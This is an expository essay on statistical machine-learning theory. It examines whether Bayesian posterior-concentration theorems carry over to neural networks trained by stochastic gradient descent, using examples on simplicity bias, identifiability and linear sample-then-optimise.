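# Whether Bayesian posterior-concentration theorems apply to networks trained by stochastic gradient descent

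## The question, and the ideas needed to ask it

In Bayesian statistics, a learner starts with a probability for every hypothesis and revises those probabilities as data come in. A posterior-concentration theorem gives conditions under which the revised probabilities concentrate near the truth, or near the best approximation to it among the learner's hypotheses, largely regardless of the starting probabilities. When the conditions fail, the starting probabilities can keep influencing the revised ones however much data the learner sees.

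Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a neural network by making a long series of small corrections to a single set of numbers. Unlike Bayesian updating, it never assigns probabilities to hypotheses. People who argue about what networks will learn still rely on the Bayesian results. Some hold that a network's built-in preferences stop mattering once the dataset is big enough, others that they always matter. Whether either side can use the theorems depends on how SGD relates to Bayesian updating, which is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

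### Two classifiers that fit the same images

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset that two quite different classifiers fit equally well. Each of its 50,000 training images stacks a handwritten digit and a small colour photograph. Every image in one class pairs a zero with a car, and every image in the other pairs a one with a truck.

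One classifier could use only the digit, and another could use only the photograph and always tell cars from trucks. They would agree on all 50,000 images but disagree on a zero stacked with a truck, a pairing that never appears in the training set.

Shah and colleagues trained four standard image-recognition networks on this dataset, and all four relied almost entirely on the digits. Replacing the photographs with random ones barely changed the networks' outputs, while replacing the digits with random ones scrambled them. The photographs were also learnable, since GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy with only the cars and trucks.

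More images of the same kind would not have broken the tie between the two imaginary classifiers. Every new image would again pair a zero with a car or a one with a truck, so both would get it right. The tie is exact only if the classifier that uses the photograph is perfect. A real one with 95.4% accuracy gets almost one image in twenty wrong, and in a large dataset those errors count against it.

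*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) avoided this complication by using strings of brackets. The networks had to label each string true or false, and two rules fitted the training labels. Under the first, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The second also requires proper nesting, so each closing bracket must match an earlier opening one. Half of the million training strings satisfied both rules and the other half satisfied neither. The training set contained no strings like ")(", which satisfies the first rule but not the second.

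Li and colleagues trained 270 small Transformers (the architecture behind current language models), all of which reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kind they were trained on. On the separating strings, some followed the counting rule, some followed the nesting rule, and a group of single-layer networks used only the first bracket. The number of layers, a penalty on large parameters and the random seed all affected which rule a network followed. Another million strings of the training kind would have given no evidence about which rule was right.

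So something other than the data determines which feature a network learns, and the training procedure is one candidate. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports an experiment on digits with a coloured patch that also indicates the label. The network trained with SGD relied more on the patch, while the one trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, relied more on the digit. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) trained networks on the stacked digits and photographs using a modified procedure that runs in rounds. Networks from late rounds carried substantially more information about the photograph than those from early rounds.

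### Training a network

A neural network is a formula with a large number of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, written together as θ. For an input x it computes an output f_θ(x). A loss function ℓ measures how far that output is from the correct label y, and the training loss is the average over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i, f_θ(x_i))

Training means making L small. As Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, set it out, gradient descent works out in which direction the loss falls fastest and takes a step that way:

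θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent uses the same update but estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step. This takes much less computation but makes the estimate somewhat noisy.

Engineers draw the initial parameters at random, typically from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. The order of the batches is also random. Two runs with the same code and data but different random seeds therefore produce networks with different parameters, and sometimes different behaviour.

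The data do not determine a network's parameters uniquely, just as the equation x + y = 10 does not determine x and y without a second equation. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use this comparison with underdetermined equations to describe a training pipeline that can return many predictors with equally good results on held-out data from the training distribution. They found that runs differing only in the random seed could rely on different shortcuts.

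Networks often have many more parameters than training examples, which gives them considerable freedom in how they fit the data. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known experiment in which networks fitted photographs with randomly assigned labels. A network that can do that could also fit the correct labels and make absurd predictions on other inputs. In practice it usually doesn't, so training must favour some of the functions that fit over others. This tendency is usually called inductive bias. Two functions fit equally well if they give the same predictions, or the same loss, on the training data, even if they differ on other inputs.

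### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics has an explicit place for favouritism of this sort. The prior P(h) is the probability a learner gives to hypothesis h before seeing any data. The likelihood P(S|h) is the probability of the data S if h is true. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of h after the data:

P(h|S) = P(S|h) P(h) / P(S)

P(S) is the same for every hypothesis and only makes the posterior add up to one. It drops out when one compares two hypotheses:

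P(h₁|S) / P(h₂|S) = [P(S|h₁) / P(S|h₂)] × [P(h₁) / P(h₂)]

The data act only through the first ratio on the right, and the prior only through the second.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the example of a coin that lands heads with probability either 0.4 or 0.6. A learner starts at odds of nine to one in favour of 0.4, but the true probability is 0.6. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 100 tosses with 60 heads, the data favour 0.6 by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, and the learner now believes in 0.6 at roughly 370 to one. At this rate, a learner who started at a million to one in favour of 0.4 would need about 170 tosses to favour 0.6, while the first learner needed fewer than 30. The prior's influence on the posterior disappears as data grow, which is called the washing out of the prior.

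Under a third hypothesis, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6 indoors and 0.4 outdoors. If all the tosses take place indoors, this hypothesis gives every observed toss the same probability as the plain 0.6 hypothesis. The likelihood ratio between the two is therefore one however many tosses there are, and their posterior odds always equal their prior odds. Statisticians say that identifiability fails when two hypotheses predict the same data, because no amount of that data can then tell them apart.

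### From parameters to functions

To compare SGD with Bayesian inference, we first have to say what the hypotheses are. Training starts from randomly drawn parameters, and the distribution they are drawn from would serve as a prior over parameters. But whether the network correctly classifies a digit or a photograph matters more than which parameters it ends with, and many parameter settings give the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters θ without changing the function the network computes.

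Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave the name "parameter-function map" to the map M that takes each parameter setting θ to the function f_θ the network computes with it. SGD changes the parameters, and M determines how the function changes as a result.

Mingard and colleagues use the map to define two distributions. They keep the functions countable by looking only at their outputs on a fixed list of inputs, the training set S and a test set. For a two-class problem, a function is then a string of zeros and ones, and functions that fit S differ only in the digits for the test inputs.

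Start with an untrained network. If P_par(θ) is the distribution from which the random parameters come, then the function prior is

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ

The bracket 1[…] equals one when the statement inside is true and zero otherwise, so the integral adds up the probability of every parameter setting that computes f. A function computed by a large region of parameter space has a high prior.

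For the likelihood, Mingard and colleagues take the strictest choice: P(S|f) is one if f gets every training example right and zero if it gets any wrong. Bayes' rule then gives the Bayesian posterior over functions,

P_B(f|S) = P(S|f) P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. Functions that make a mistake on S drop to zero. The others keep the proportions they had in the prior, rescaled to add up to one. One could sample from P_B with no training at all, by drawing random parameters, checking whether the network fits S, and throwing the draw away if it does not. This is guess and check. It is hopelessly slow for most problems, but it samples the posterior exactly.

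The second distribution describes what training does. Write θ₀ for the parameters at the start and θ₁ for those at the end:

P_SGD(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ₁) = f] P_SGD(θ₁|θ₀, S) P_par(θ₀) dθ₀ dθ₁

P_SGD(f|S) is the share of training runs that end with the network computing the function f, where each run begins at a random start and applies SGD on S until the network classifies every training example correctly. Mingard and colleagues discard runs that never reach a perfect fit, and they allow the starting distribution to differ a little from the one that defines the prior. The middle factor contains everything specific to the optimiser, including the batch size, the learning rate and the stopping rule.

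P_B is the share of the parameter space fitting the data that belongs to f, and P_SGD is the share of starting points from which SGD ends at f. The two can differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one random network in a billion fits the stacked images, and that nine in ten of those read the digit. Then P_B assigns 0.9 to the networks that read the digit. Nearly every SGD run starts from a network that doesn't fit the images, and where it ends depends on the slopes along its path. The two definitions are consistent with half, nine-tenths or all of the runs ending at networks that read the digit.

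P_SGD can also be narrow or wide. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks of three architectures on drawings whose colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied on colour far more than on the other cues, with little variation over ten random starts. In the bracket experiment, by contrast, the seed alone could determine which rule a network followed in many of the settings.

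### Two claims with the same gap

In *Inductive biases stick around*, an online forum post, Hubinger (2019) describes an argument that he had sometimes heard and thinks is wrong. According to this argument, a Bayesian prior has a negligible effect once there are enough data. Because training sets keep growing, the inductive biases of training (what a network is disposed to learn) will eventually have a negligible effect too.

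The opposing claim also has a Bayesian basis. Data can override a prior preference between two hypotheses only if the hypotheses predict different data. The digit reader and the perfect photograph reader predict the same labels for every image supplied in training, so a preference between them should survive any amount of training.

For an ideal Bayesian learner, there is no conflict. The coin tosses outweighed its preference for 0.4 but did not change any preference it had between the plain 0.6 coin and the one that behaves differently outdoors. The disagreement would then be about which of these situations a given network is in.

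But the theorems are about posteriors, and a network trained by SGD is a draw from P_SGD. Both claims therefore need some reason to think that what holds for P_B also holds for P_SGD, though this is easier to miss for the second. In a posterior, the odds between two functions that both fit the data stay fixed as more data of the same kind accumulate. The definition of P_SGD does not imply this. Another 50,000 stacked images would change the loss surface, the batches and the length of training, so the share of runs ending at a digit reader could drift in either direction even though the new images favour neither function. A bias in SGD could therefore persist without the odds staying fixed, as they do when the bias comes from a prior.

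Mingard and colleagues asked how similar P_SGD and P_B are. If they are close across many architectures and datasets, the function prior largely determines which functions SGD finds, and Bayesian reasoning about trained networks has some basis. If they differ a lot, SGD is itself an important source of bias, and results about posteriors need not apply to the networks it trains. They found a strong correlation between the two distributions, with differences that depend on the optimiser's settings.

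Even if SGD approximates a posterior, the theorems apply only if their premises also hold. Do those premises hold for neural networks, where identifiability fails easily? Does SGD sample functions as a posterior would, exactly or nearly, and under what conditions? When several functions fit the data equally well, what determines which of them training produces?

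## What the concentration theorems prove and what they require

With only two hypotheses, a one-line calculation shows how more data affects a Bayesian learner. The concentration theorems extend that calculation to infinitely many hypotheses, and most of their conditions address problems that arise in the extension.

### Two rules

Suppose that rules A and B each give a probability to every label y that an input x might have, written p(y|x, A) and p(y|x, B). The likelihood of a rule after n independent examples is the product of the probabilities it gave to the observed labels. How often each input turns up is the same under both rules, so it cancels. Posterior odds are prior odds times the likelihood ratio, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum:

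log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [p(y_i|x_i, B) / p(y_i|x_i, A)]

The log posterior odds between two rules equal the log prior odds plus one term per example, which is the log of the ratio of the probabilities the rules give to that example's label. These terms don't depend on the prior. If the examples come independently from one distribution and the average term isn't zero, the sum of the terms grows in proportion to the number of examples and eventually outweighs any finite log prior odds. If the two rules give the same probability to every label that occurs, each term is log 1 = 0 and the odds stay at their prior value.

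Suppose A and B are the only two rules, and the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against B. On inputs where the rules disagree, B assigns probability 0.8 to the observed label and A assigns it 0.2, so each such input multiplies the odds in B's favour by four. Five of these inputs multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes them about even. Ten multiply the odds by about a million, to about 1,000 to 1 in B's favour. If one training example in a hundred is such an input, it takes about 1,000 examples to get ten. If the rules never disagree on the training inputs, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 against B no matter how many examples there are.

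This arithmetic slightly favors B, because it assumes that the observed label is always the one B rates more likely. If B's probabilities are exactly right, one label in five is the less likely one, and it divides the odds by four. Reaching odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of B then takes about 17 separating inputs, or about 1,700 examples.

If B started at odds of a million to one against, it would need only five more inputs in its favour. But if separating inputs occur once in 10,000 examples rather than once in a hundred, B needs a hundred times as much data. So a preference can persist through a very large training set because the relevant examples are rare, even when the theorems guarantee that it will eventually disappear.

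### Doob's theorem

With infinitely many hypotheses, the true one can become more probable than each alternative and still not receive most of the posterior probability, because there are so many alternatives. Joseph Doob published the first general theorem about this case in 1949, with only a sketch of the proof. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) supplies the details.

The model is a family of distributions P_θ, one for each θ in a set Θ, with a prior Π over Θ. The observations X₁, X₂, … come independently from P_θ₀, where θ₀ is the true value. Apart from a technical condition, the theorem requires only identifiability: if θ ≠ θ′, then P_θ ≠ P_θ′. There is then a set Θ₁ with Π(Θ₁) = 1 such that, for every θ₀ in Θ₁ and every neighbourhood U of θ₀,

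Π(U | X₁, …, X_n) → 1 as n → ∞, with probability 1

The proof combines two facts. First, a Bayesian learner's probability for any statement about θ is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value is its present value. It is also bounded, so it converges. Second, an infinite sequence of observations determines θ₀, because the observed frequencies converge to the true probabilities and, by identifiability, only one θ gives those probabilities. The learner's probability for a true statement therefore converges to one.

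The theorem's weakness is that its set of exceptions, despite having prior probability zero, may be large in every other sense. A prior with all its weight on a single value θ* satisfies the theorem, yet a learner who starts with it never learns any other value. Miller replies that a sensible prior avoids this. In a finite-dimensional model with a prior density that is positive everywhere, the exceptions have zero volume, but the theorem still doesn't show whether a particular θ₀ is one of them. David Freedman showed in 1963 that in infinite-dimensional models the exceptions can be very numerous even under a prior that looks reasonable.

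A network with a fixed architecture has finitely many parameters, and the bell-shaped distribution from which engineers draw them is positive everywhere. That looks like good territory for Doob's theorem, except that many values of θ give the same function, and so the same P_θ. The same problem arises in mixture models, whose components can trade labels. *Consistency of mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (2022) gets round it by treating equivalent parameter settings as one hypothesis and applying Doob's theorem to the collapsed model. For networks, the corresponding step is to work with functions instead of parameters. (Sumio Watanabe's theory of degenerate models describes what happens to the posterior over the parameters themselves.)

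Working with functions removes the duplicates, but it does not separate the digit reader from the perfect photograph reader. Merging those two as well would make Doob's theorem apply again, but its conclusion would cover only what the merged functions share, which is their behaviour on the training distribution.

### Schwartz's theorem

Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 has conditions that one can check for a particular truth P₀. The first uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

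D(P₀‖P) = average, over X drawn from P₀, of log [p₀(X) / p(X)]

where p₀ and p are the probability densities of P₀ and P. This is the amount by which one observation, on average, shifts the log-odds from P towards the truth. Schwartz required the prior to give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the truth measured this way:

Π{P : D(P₀‖P) < ε} > 0 for every ε > 0

Her second condition is that the data can in principle distinguish P₀ from distributions far from it. For a neighbourhood U of P₀, there must be statistical tests φ_n, where φ_n is the probability of rejecting P₀ after n observations. E₀ and E_P denote averages over data from P₀ and from P. As n grows, the probability of wrongly rejecting P₀ must go to zero, E₀[φ_n] → 0, and so must the largest probability of wrongly accepting it over all P outside U, sup E_P[1 − φ_n] → 0. If both conditions hold, the posterior probability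 of U converges to one.

To see why these two conditions are enough, write the posterior weight outside U as a fraction:

Π(outside U | X₁, …, X_n) = ∫_{outside U} ∏ [p(X_i)/p₀(X_i)] dΠ(P) / ∫ ∏ [p(X_i)/p₀(X_i)] dΠ(P)

Prior weight near the truth keeps the denominator from shrinking faster than e^(−nε), for any ε > 0. Tests make the numerator shrink exponentially at a fixed rate. Since ε can be chosen below that rate, the fraction goes to zero.

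Schwartz's theorem improves on Doob's because it guarantees consistency at every truth that meets its conditions, with no unidentified exceptions (*Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors*, 2019). The second condition, that suitable tests exist, always holds when the hypotheses are densities and U is a neighbourhood in the weak sense, where distributions are close if they give similar averages to bounded continuous functions (*Continuous logistic Gaussian random measure fields for spatial distributional modelling*, 2021). The conditions are also stricter than necessary. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) describes a model in which the posterior is consistent even though no prior satisfies Schwartz's first condition. A network's posterior might therefore concentrate even if that condition fails.

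The first condition is unusually strict for the Bayesian posterior over functions that Mingard and colleagues define. Their likelihood is one if a function fits every training label and zero otherwise, so a function that disagrees with the truth on even a small share of inputs has infinite divergence from it. The prior must therefore give positive probability to functions that match the truth on essentially the whole training distribution. If mislabelling gives two copies of one image different labels, no function fits and the posterior doesn't exist. A likelihood that gives every label some probability, as rules A and B do, avoids both problems.

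### Blackwell and Dubins on merging opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins asked in 1962 when two people who see the same data must come to agree. Let P and Q be their probability distributions over entire infinite sequences of observations. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In that case, with probability one under Q,

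sup_E |P(E | X₁, …, X_n) − Q(E | X₁, …, X_n)| → 0

where E ranges over all events, including events about the whole infinite future. The two people's predictions merge.

This theorem does not require identifiability. If two learners disagree about how a coin behaves outdoors but see only indoor tosses, their predictions about further indoor tosses will still converge. But their beliefs about outdoor tosses will continue to depend on their priors.

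The theorem requires absolute continuity, and *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) includes a proof that this condition is essentially necessary. Someone certain that a coin lands heads 40% of the time gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of 60%, and will never agree with someone certain that the frequency is 60%. A learner meets the condition by giving the true distribution any positive probability, because any event with probability zero under the learner's mixture then also has probability zero under the true distribution. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) adds that the theorem, on its usual Bayesian reading, concerns only a Bayesian's beliefs. For the merged opinions to be accurate, Q has to be the distribution that generates the data.

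The result partly supports the argument that Hubinger criticised. Among ideal Bayesian learners who don't rule out each other's expectations, differences in the prior stop affecting predictions about more data of the same kind. The theorem doesn't cover predictions about other kinds of data.

### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Few people think any setting of a network's parameters gives exactly the true distribution of labels. Robert Berk showed in the 1960s that, under suitable conditions, if a model does not contain the true distribution, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, extended the analysis to infinite-dimensional models and proved how fast the posterior concentrates.

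Write P* for the closest hypothesis. Their main theorem needs a sequence ε_n that shrinks to zero, though more slowly than 1/√n, and two conditions that resemble Schwartz's:

Π(B(ε_n)) ≥ e^(−L n ε_n²), for some constant L

N(ε) ≤ e^(n ε_n²), for every ε > ε_n

B(ε_n) is a small Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of P*, so the first condition is again about prior weight. N(ε) is the number of convex sets of a certain testable kind needed to cover the hypotheses at distance between ε and 2ε from P*. It measures the model's complexity, and keeping it small guarantees that the necessary tests exist. Under these conditions, the posterior puts almost all its weight within a constant multiple of ε_n of P*. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that prior weight alone is no longer enough.

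The divergence D(P₀‖P) equals the expected value of −log p(X) minus a constant that doesn't depend on P. Minimising it is therefore the same as minimising the expected loss when the loss is the negative log-probability of the correct label, a standard choice for classifiers. So P*, the closest distribution to P₀ in the model, is the one that best predicts, on average, data from the training distribution. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that in regression, a learner who wrongly assumes bell-shaped noise can still recover the right regression function.

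There may be several closest hypotheses, and Kleijn and van der Vaart distinguish two ways this can happen. In one, the hypotheses agree wherever data can fall and differ only where the true density is zero, so observations can't shift the posterior from one to another. The digit reader and the perfect photograph reader are an example, as are rules A and B when no training input separates them.

In the other, the hypotheses make different predictions that are equally good on average. In Kleijn and van der Vaart's example, the data come from a bell curve centred on 0, but the model allows only centres at or below −1 or at or above 1. The curves centred on −1 and 1 are equally close to the truth. But each observation x adds 2x to the log-odds between them, so after n observations the log-odds have typically moved around 2√n in one direction or the other. After 10,000 observations that is about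 200, far more than any ordinary prior preference. Chance variation in the data then determines which hypothesis is favoured, and this can change as more data arrive.

For two networks with the same expected loss, the prior alone therefore determines their posterior odds if both give the same probabilities on every training example. If they make their mistakes on different examples, random variation in the training sample can easily outweigh the prior.

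### Theorems for Bayesian neural networks

Since 2018, statisticians have proved that these results hold for particular Bayesian neural networks, meaning networks with a prior over their parameters and a posterior obtained by conditioning on data. The usual setting is regression, where each output is Y_i = f₀(x_i) + noise and the unknown function f₀ has d inputs and smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. With n observations, no method's worst-case error over such functions can shrink faster than n^(−β/(2β+d)), which is called the minimax rate.

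Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, proved that a posterior over deep networks can reach that rate up to a logarithmic factor. The networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Under the "spike-and-slab" prior, each parameter is either exactly zero or uniform between −1 and 1, and the number of non-zero parameters and the width of the network also have priors. The posterior adapts to the smoothness of f₀, so the user doesn't have to know it. The posterior probability of networks much larger than necessary also goes to zero.

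A minimax rate can still be slow. For β = 1 and a single input, the error shrinks as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. With ten inputs, the exponent is −1/12, and halving the error takes 4,096 times as much data. Later theorems prove faster rates for functions composed of simpler ones that each depend on only a few variables, because the number of those variables then replaces d.

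Hardly anyone trains networks with a spike-and-slab prior. Kong and Kim (2024), in *Posterior concentrations of fully-connected Bayesian neural networks with general priors*, proved near-minimax rates for fully connected networks with independent Gaussian priors on the parameters, the most common choice in practice. They require only that, on any box around zero, the prior density be at least δ^T, where T is the number of parameters and δ may depend on the size of the box but not on T. Their results cover both regression and two-class classification. Castillo and Egels (2024), in *Posterior and variational inference for deep neural networks with heavy-tailed weights*, instead use priors that make very large parameters fairly common, and obtain a posterior that adapts to both the smoothness of f₀ and its hidden low-dimensional structure. Their results are mainly for a tempered posterior, which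 weakens the likelihood by raising it to a fixed power below one. They prove similar rates for a variational approximation, which replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family. Finding that approximation involves optimising a whole distribution over parameters, whereas SGD adjusts a single setting of them.

In all three works, the prior changes with the sample size n. Kong and Kim let the network's depth increase with log n and its width with a power of n. Strictly speaking, their theorem therefore describes a series of learners with ever larger networks, not one learner whose prior is gradually overcome by data. Nguyen, Westerhout and Arbel (2026), in *Sieve-free ReLU Bayesian priors with near-minimax posterior contraction*, removed this dependence on n for networks with one hidden layer. They draw the width at random from a fixed distribution, such as probability 2^(−k)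 for width k, and then draw the parameters from uniform, Gaussian or heavier-tailed distributions that may depend on the width but not on n. For β up to 1, the squared error shrinks at the rate (log n / n)^(2β/(2β+d)), once outputs are clipped at a limit estimated from the data. They prove this for a tempered posterior and leave the ordinary posterior and deep networks open.

Reaching the right answer eventually is compatible with the prior mattering a great deal along the way. In a model with a fixed, finite number of parameters, the prior normally drops out of the asymptotic rate, but in the infinite-dimensional models used for unknown functions the rate depends heavily on it, as *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) points out. Agapiou, Castillo and Egels (2026), in *Leveraging tails for adaptation*, give an exact price. They consider a function on an interval, written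 as a sum of waves with random coefficients, and a prior that expects smoothness α when the truth has a lower smoothness β. Here p describes how quickly the prior's tails fall off, with smaller p for heavier tails. For p up to 1, there are truths towards which the posterior cannot contract faster than

n^(−β / (2β + p(α − β) + 1))

With β = 1, α = 3 and p = 1, the exponent is −1/5 instead of the optimal −1/3, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data instead of eight times. A prior with heavier tails corrects the exponent, which more data cannot do. Agapiou and colleagues prove that heavier tails similarly help one-hidden-layer networks with far more units than necessary.

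The theorems also depend on what they count as error. Polson and Ročková average the squared difference between f and f₀ over the n training inputs themselves. The later network results average it over P_X, the distribution those inputs come from:

‖f − f₀‖² = ∫ (f(x) − f₀(x))² dP_X(x)

Inputs that have zero probability under P_X contribute nothing to this integral. Nguyen and colleagues mention an extreme case in which every training input is the same point. The learner then has to estimate only one value of f₀, and the squared error can shrink as fast as 1/n. The error by this measure can therefore be very small even if the learner is wrong about f₀ at every other input.

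### The premises to test

Anyone who wants to apply these theorems to a network trained by SGD has to check the following premises.

- The prior is fixed before the data arrive. The distribution of initial parameters is an obvious candidate, but engineers often choose the architecture and its size after seeing how earlier versions performed.
- Conditioning is exact, although some theorems allow a tempered or variational posterior. SGD has to produce networks with roughly the posterior's probabilities.
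- The truth lies within the prior's support, so that every neighbourhood of it has positive prior weight. If it doesn't, Berk's theorem and Kleijn and van der Vaart's put the best available approximation in its place, under further conditions.
- The data come from one distribution. Doob and Schwartz assumed independent draws from a single source. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which the draws are independent but not identically distributed, and a theorem of Doob's type fails.
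- The hypotheses are identifiable from data of the kind supplied. Without this, the theorems can still promise good predictions about further data of that kind, but nothing beyond it.

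## Linear models and very wide networks: where gradient descent is a Bayesian sampler, and where it stops being one

In linear regression with noise-free labels, gradient descent from a random starting point draws exact samples from a Bayesian posterior. All the randomness comes from the initial weights, with no noise added during training. The short proof also shows which changes to training break this match.

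### Sample-then-optimise

A linear model predicts f_w(x) = x·w, a weighted sum of input features. The features may be complicated functions of the raw input, as long as the prediction is linear in the weights w. If the loss is squared error, the example (x_i, y_i) contributes a gradient proportional to

(x_i·w − y_i) x_i

For a linear model, the gradient of the loss on one training example is a number times the input vector, so every training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weight vector w. We can split w into a seen part, which such combinations can change, and an unseen part, which is perpendicular to every training input. Training adjusts the seen part until the model fits the labels, and the unseen part keeps its initial value.

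Write X for the matrix whose rows are the training inputs, leaving out redundant examples, and y for the list of labels. If there are more weights than examples and the learning rate is small enough for training to converge, it ends at

w_∞ = w₀ + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹(y − Xw₀)

This is the point closest to the start w₀ among all weights that fit the training data. Random batches don't change the result, because a batch gradient is also a combination of training inputs. Momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to each new one, doesn't change it either.

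Suppose the Bayesian prior is a standard Gaussian, so the weights are independent with mean zero and variance one. This distribution is the same in every direction, so the seen and unseen parts are also independent. Noise-free labels determine the seen part and carry no information about the unseen part. In the posterior, the seen part is therefore fixed at the one value that fits the labels, and the unseen part keeps its prior distribution.

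If we draw w₀ from that prior and train, the seen part moves to the value that fits the data, while the unseen part is still a draw from the prior. The trained weights are therefore an exact draw from the posterior.

Matthews, Hron, Turner and Ghahramani presented this procedure, called sample-then-optimise, at the NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017). Lyle, Schut and colleagues used it in *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) to estimate the probability that a linear model assigns to a whole dataset. They trained on the first i − 1 examples, recorded the loss on example i, and repeated this for every i. Because each trained model is a posterior draw, the sum of these losses gives a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. In practice the draws are only approximate because training takes steps of finite size, as *Generalization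 Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) notes.

Both the washing-out theorem and its failure carry over to this kind of training. Once the training inputs span every direction, every run ends at the same weights, wherever it starts. If the inputs have no component along some direction, training never changes the weights' initial value along it.

### Two features that always agree

Suppose a model has two features that are always equal in training, and the correct label is their common value. The model fits the training data whenever its two weights sum to 1. The weights start at (0.3, −0.1), which sum to 0.2. Because the features are equal, both weights receive the same gradient. Each rises by 0.4, and training stops at (0.7, 0.3).

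Training leaves the difference between the weights at 0.4. A million more examples of the same kind would not change it, since the model already fits them all and their gradients are zero. But the difference affects predictions when the two features have different values. The model predicts 0.7 on the input (1, 0) and 0.3 on (0, 1). If training had started at (−0.1, 0.3), it would predict 0.3 and 0.7 instead.

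Under the standard Gaussian prior, the difference between the weights has mean 0 and variance 2, and the training data don't affect this distribution. Given that the weights sum to 1, the first weight is one half plus half the difference, so its posterior has mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. Across random starts, the first weight of the trained model has exactly the same distribution.

With noise-free labels, a Bayesian learner can determine the difference between the two weights from a single input on which the features disagree. Gradient descent also learns the difference, but more slowly. If one example in 10,000 has the features (1, −1) and the rest have (1, 1), the average loss is only about a ten-thousandth as steep along the difference as along the sum, for errors of the same size. The model could fit almost all of its training set while the difference was still close to its initial value.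 Even in this simple case, the Bayesian result applies only after training has converged.

### Small changes that break the match

Starting every run at zero removes the spread, so in the two-feature example they all end at (0.5, 0.5). In general, training from zero gives the minimum-norm solution Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y, the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. This solution is the posterior mean rather than a draw from the posterior. In the example, it always predicts 0.5 on (1, 0), while predictions drawn from the posterior vary widely there.

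The match also depends on the shape of the starting distribution. Suppose the prior gives the first weight variance 4 and the second variance 1, and the data show that the weights sum to 1. The posterior means are then 0.8 and 0.2, because the weight with the larger variance accounts for more of the sum. Gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts, so over random starts the trained weights average 0.5 each. Giving the first weight four times the learning rate of the second restores the exact posterior. Gradient descent samples the posterior only if it scales each weight's corrections in proportion to that weight's prior variance.

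Engineers don't usually arrange this. They give the weights in wider layers a smaller initial variance without adjusting the learning rates to match, as Wenger, Coker and colleagues (2025) describe in *Variational Deep Learning via Implicit Regularization*. They also prove a result for linear models with any Gaussian prior, in which SGD trains the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over weights, starting at the prior, with a loss that doesn't include the prior. Among the distributions that minimise the expected loss, SGD ends at the one closest to the prior in 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Bayesian conditioning instead reweights the prior and keeps the weights that fit the data. The two methods give the same distribution for a standard Gaussian prior with noise-free labels, but not when the prior variances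 are 4 and 1.

Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, shrinks the unseen part. If each step multiplies every weight by 0.999 before the gradient update, the difference of 0.4 falls to about 0.15 after 1,000 steps and to about 0.00002 after 10,000. People often justify weight decay as a Gaussian prior. With a suitable strength, it does lead to the most probable weights under the posterior, but every run then ends at those same weights instead of at a different sample from the posterior.

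When labels are noisy, an exact draw requires a different penalty. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) credits the method to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010. For independent label noise of variance σ² and a standard Gaussian prior, it amounts to minimising

(1/σ²) Σ (y_i + ε_i − x_i·w)² + ‖w − w₀‖²

where w₀ is a fresh draw from the prior and each ε_i is fresh noise of variance σ². The penalty pulls the weights towards their own random starting point instead of towards zero, and the extra noise in the labels supplies the remaining uncertainty. Ordinary training has neither. If the inputs span every direction and there are more noisy examples than weights, it ends at the least-squares fit from every start, while the Bayesian posterior still has some width.

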